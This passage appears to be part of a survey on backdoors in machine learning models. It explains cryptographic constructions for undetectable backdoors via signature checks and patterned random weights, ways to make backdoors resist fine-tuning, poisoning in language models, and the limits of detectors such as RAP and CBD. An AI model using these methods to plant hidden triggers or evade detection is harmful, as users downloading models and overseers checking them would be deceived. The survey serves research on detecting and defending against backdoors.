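|---|---|---|
| ONION (2020) | Deleting ill-fitting words lowers attack success by 56 points on average | Inserted words and one fixed sentence |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | Most defences fail against adaptive attacks | Image classifiers, with one attack adapted to four defences |
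| NeuBA's inventors (2021) | Fine-pruning works best of three removal methods | Their own attack, with settings chosen by people who knew the triggers |
| Shen and colleagues (2021) | Pruning is ineffective | Their own attack, apparently without fine-tuning after the pruning |
| *Hidden Killer* (2021) | ONION hardly affects sentence-structure triggers, and rewriting inputs costs too much accuracy | One structure trigger, with rewriting tested only on film reviews |
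| RAP (2021) | Nearly all triggered texts are detectable with about 1% false positives | Fixed words and sentences |

Defences for text models did work, but only against conspicuous or fixed triggers. The RAP paper had warned that an attacker could train a model to remove the difference RAP measures, and RAP did fail almost completely on the model trained to evade DAN. These results fit the verdict that no defence was reliable, if a reliable defence must also stop attackers who know how it works, but some defences did stop some attacks.

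All of this evidence comes from testing particular attacks against particular defences. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such work can lead to "cat-and-mouse games", and they set out to prove what a defender cannot do.

### A trigger that requires a signature

Their first construction uses digital signatures. The attacker has a secret key for signing messages and puts the matching public key, $vk$, into the model. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one.

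The attacker treats each input as a message $m$ followed by some less important data $z$, such as the lowest-order bits of a picture's pixel values. The backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ runs the original model $h$ alongside a signature check:

$$\tilde{h}(m,z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \text{ under } vk \\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

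To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs $m$ and replaces $z$ with the signature. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so any tester who found such an input by querying the model would have forged a signature. If the signature has 256 bits and only one value is valid for a given message, a random guess succeeds with probability $2^{-256}$, and cleverer searches do no better in practice if the signature scheme is secure.

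Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and sees only the model's answers. An attacker can then backdoor any classifier so that no such tester can distinguish it from the original. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't construct a new one, because old signatures don't help in signing a new message.

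A user who downloads the weights is in a better position than one who can only query the model, for whom detecting the backdoor is impossible. Searching for a trigger would still be hopeless, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, so someone who read the network carefully might find it. That person would then have the public key and could check every input for a valid signature, which could make triggered inputs easy to catch.

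Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers as before but gradient-based training can't change it. A user who fine-tuned such a network would soon notice that it wasn't learning. An attacker who protects only the signature check is more worrying. According to the paper, most natural versions of the check already resist this kind of training.

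### When the defender sees the weights

The second construction withstands a defender who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of networks. In its main version, the network has a single hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The program draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine.

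Suppose the expression in the inner brackets of one cosine is 0.1, which gives $\cos(36°) \approx 0.81$. If the secret vector adds 0.5 to that expression, the result is $\cos(216°) \approx -0.81$. When all the cosines change sign, their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

A defender who could tell the patterned numbers from ordinary random ones could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers consider infeasible to solve. This argument applies to every efficient detector, including spectral signatures. The paper also gives a similar construction for a one-layer network with the more common ReLU function, based on a different hardness assumption.

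The cosine backdoor's weakness is that the same secret vector works for every input. Anyone who obtained an input with and without the trigger could subtract one from the other to learn the vector. Unlike the signature backdoor, it is undetectable in the weights but easy to copy and filter once someone has seen it used.

The proof also doesn't extend to the models people normally download, for two reasons given in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). It needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. It also doesn't address how to get a hidden signal through many layers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the stronger guarantee holds for this specific construction.

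*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability to a wider class of networks by using obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it computes. The form of obfuscation it needs is still impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that even the networks without a backdoor in the 2024 result must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary networks don't. It aims for statistical undetectability, which would hold against a defender with unlimited computing power.

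### Why ordinary poisoned models are different

Goldwasser and colleagues summarise their results by saying that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their results show that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, but not that this holds for backdoors planted with poisoned examples. The attacker in their constructions builds in a signature check or tampers with the random numbers. They suggest that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can find traces of it.

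Kaneko (2026) proved part of this distinction in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The trigger may be any rule, such as a writing style, that divides inputs into triggered and clean. The attacker's training program learns this rule from $m$ labelled examples, so a defender with $m$ labelled examples of the same kind could run the same program and learn the rule too.

Suppose an attacker's 1,000 examples produce a model whose backdoor activates on 98% of triggered inputs and 1% of clean ones. A defender with another 1,000 such examples could train a copy and use it to filter out triggered inputs, with similar error rates. If the trigger rule were as hard to learn as a cryptographic secret, the attacker couldn't train a model to follow it either, and the backdoor wouldn't work.

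Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a secret that made it a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem is of little immediate help to someone downloading a model, because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. It could help after an attack, once investigators have collected some. An attack that needs few examples should also be easy to reconstruct. Kaneko proves nothing about detecting a backdoored model or removing the backdoor, and excludes attackers who write a secret directly into the weights.

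### Detection as a hypothesis test

Detecting a backdoored model means choosing between two hypotheses, that the model is clean and that it has a backdoor. If a detector wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of clean models and misses a share $\beta$ of backdoored ones, then $\alpha + \beta$ should be well below 1, the sum it would get by flagging models at random. For example, flagging 30% of models at random gives $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.7$.

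*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proved that universal detection, in which the detector assumes nothing about the attacker, is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values. Unlike the signature result, this limit does not depend on how hard it is to forge a signature.

A spam filter that accepts every message containing a certain company's name may have a backdoor, or it may have learned to do so from honest users who always wanted that company's messages. The filter behaves the same way in both cases, so to call it backdoored, the defender must assume something about what honest training would have produced or what an attacker would want.

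Pichler and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule out detection in specific situations. Practical detectors rely on assumptions. Neural Cleanse, for example, is built on the assumption that the trigger is a small patch that works on every picture. The theorem means that detectors will always need such assumptions. Microsoft's strict condition for a scanner, that it assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour, therefore can't be met if taken literally and applied to all possible attacks.

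### Certified detection for small triggers

A detector can come with a guarantee if its assumptions are stated. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents one for image classifiers. It takes one clean picture from each class, makes many copies of each with random noise added, and records the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. It then averages each class's share over all the pictures and takes the largest average.

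In a clean network with four classes, most noisy copies should keep the class of their original picture, so each class gets about a quarter of the copies. In a backdoored network, the noise may push many copies into the trigger's region. If the attacker's class gets 60% of the copies of three pictures and all the copies of the fourth, its average share is 70%.

To decide what is too high, the defender trains several small clean models and computes the same number for each. Let $s$ be the resulting threshold, $\sigma$ the strength of the noise and $\Delta$ the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the test pictures. Let $\pi$ be the lowest share of noisy triggered copies, over those pictures, that still get the attacker's label. The detector is certain to flag the model if

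$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-s) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $s = 0.5$, a trigger that survives noise 95% of the time is certain to be found if its size is below $1.64\sigma$. If it survives only 70% of the time, the limit falls to $0.52\sigma$, and at 50% there is no guarantee at all.

Xiang and colleagues tested small random patterns as triggers, in attacks that all succeeded more than 90% of the time. The middle columns show how many backdoored models the detector found and how many met the condition for the guarantee.

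| Pictures | Found | Guaranteed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These triggers were no larger than 0.75, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single value by 0.75 reaches that limit, and a yellow sticker on a stop sign would exceed it many times over. The guarantee also covers only one trigger and one target class. An attacker who knows the rule can use a larger or more fragile trigger. A signature is an extremely fragile trigger, because noise in almost any of its bits makes it invalid.

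The method has no direct counterpart for text. A defender could add noise to the word embeddings, but the guarantee would then hold only within a certain distance between embeddings. An attacker could insert a fluent sentence that is far outside that limit and still looks harmless to a reader.

### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed running the model on several noisy versions of each input and averaging the answers. If the correct answers change smoothly with the input, this reduces accuracy only slightly and neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or add error-correcting codes so that a signature used as the trigger still works when noise corrupts part of it.

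In TrojanZoo, Pang and colleagues tested a noise-averaging defence against eight attacks. It lowered one attack's success rate by 89 points and the others' by at most half a point. The attack it weakened resembles the signature construction, in that it adds a separate module to the network to recognise an exact trigger. Noise may therefore work best against the kind of backdoor that is hardest to find by testing, and fail against ordinary ones.

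Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender can mitigate or remove some backdoors without detecting them. The defender needs no access to the model beyond its outputs, but must know something about the structure of the correct outputs. The techniques draw on random self-reducibility, the property that a function's value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs.

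A standard example is a model that should multiply by 3 and give the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the attacker has made it give a wrong output for 20, when the correct output is 60. The user picks a random number, say 35, and runs the model on 35 and on $20 + 35 = 55$. The model outputs 4 and 64, and the difference is 60, so the user gets the correct output without giving the model the trigger, 20. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, each such calculation fails at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several random numbers makes failure rarer.

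This defence would work even against the signature backdoor, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the trigger. But nobody knows a comparable rule for deciding whether a film review is positive. The opinion in one review doesn't follow from the opinions in two random ones, so the proof doesn't yet help users of language models.

### When a defender can win

Christiano and colleagues, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), studied more generally when a defender can detect a triggered input. In their game, the attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer at the trigger but behaves the same almost everywhere else. The defender then sees the changed function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker cannot pick the input where a change is easiest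 to hide.

If both sides have unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the same kind of function from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is strictly easier, so a defender can sometimes catch triggers even when nobody could learn the function. But defence becomes impossible if the functions are complex enough to support obfuscation.

Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so in principle the defender probably loses. However, current attackers don't have practical obfuscation, and most train their backdoors with poisoned examples instead of designing the function directly. But real attackers choose their triggers deliberately, so even where a defender can win under the theorem, that doesn't protect users against the trigger an attacker would prefer.
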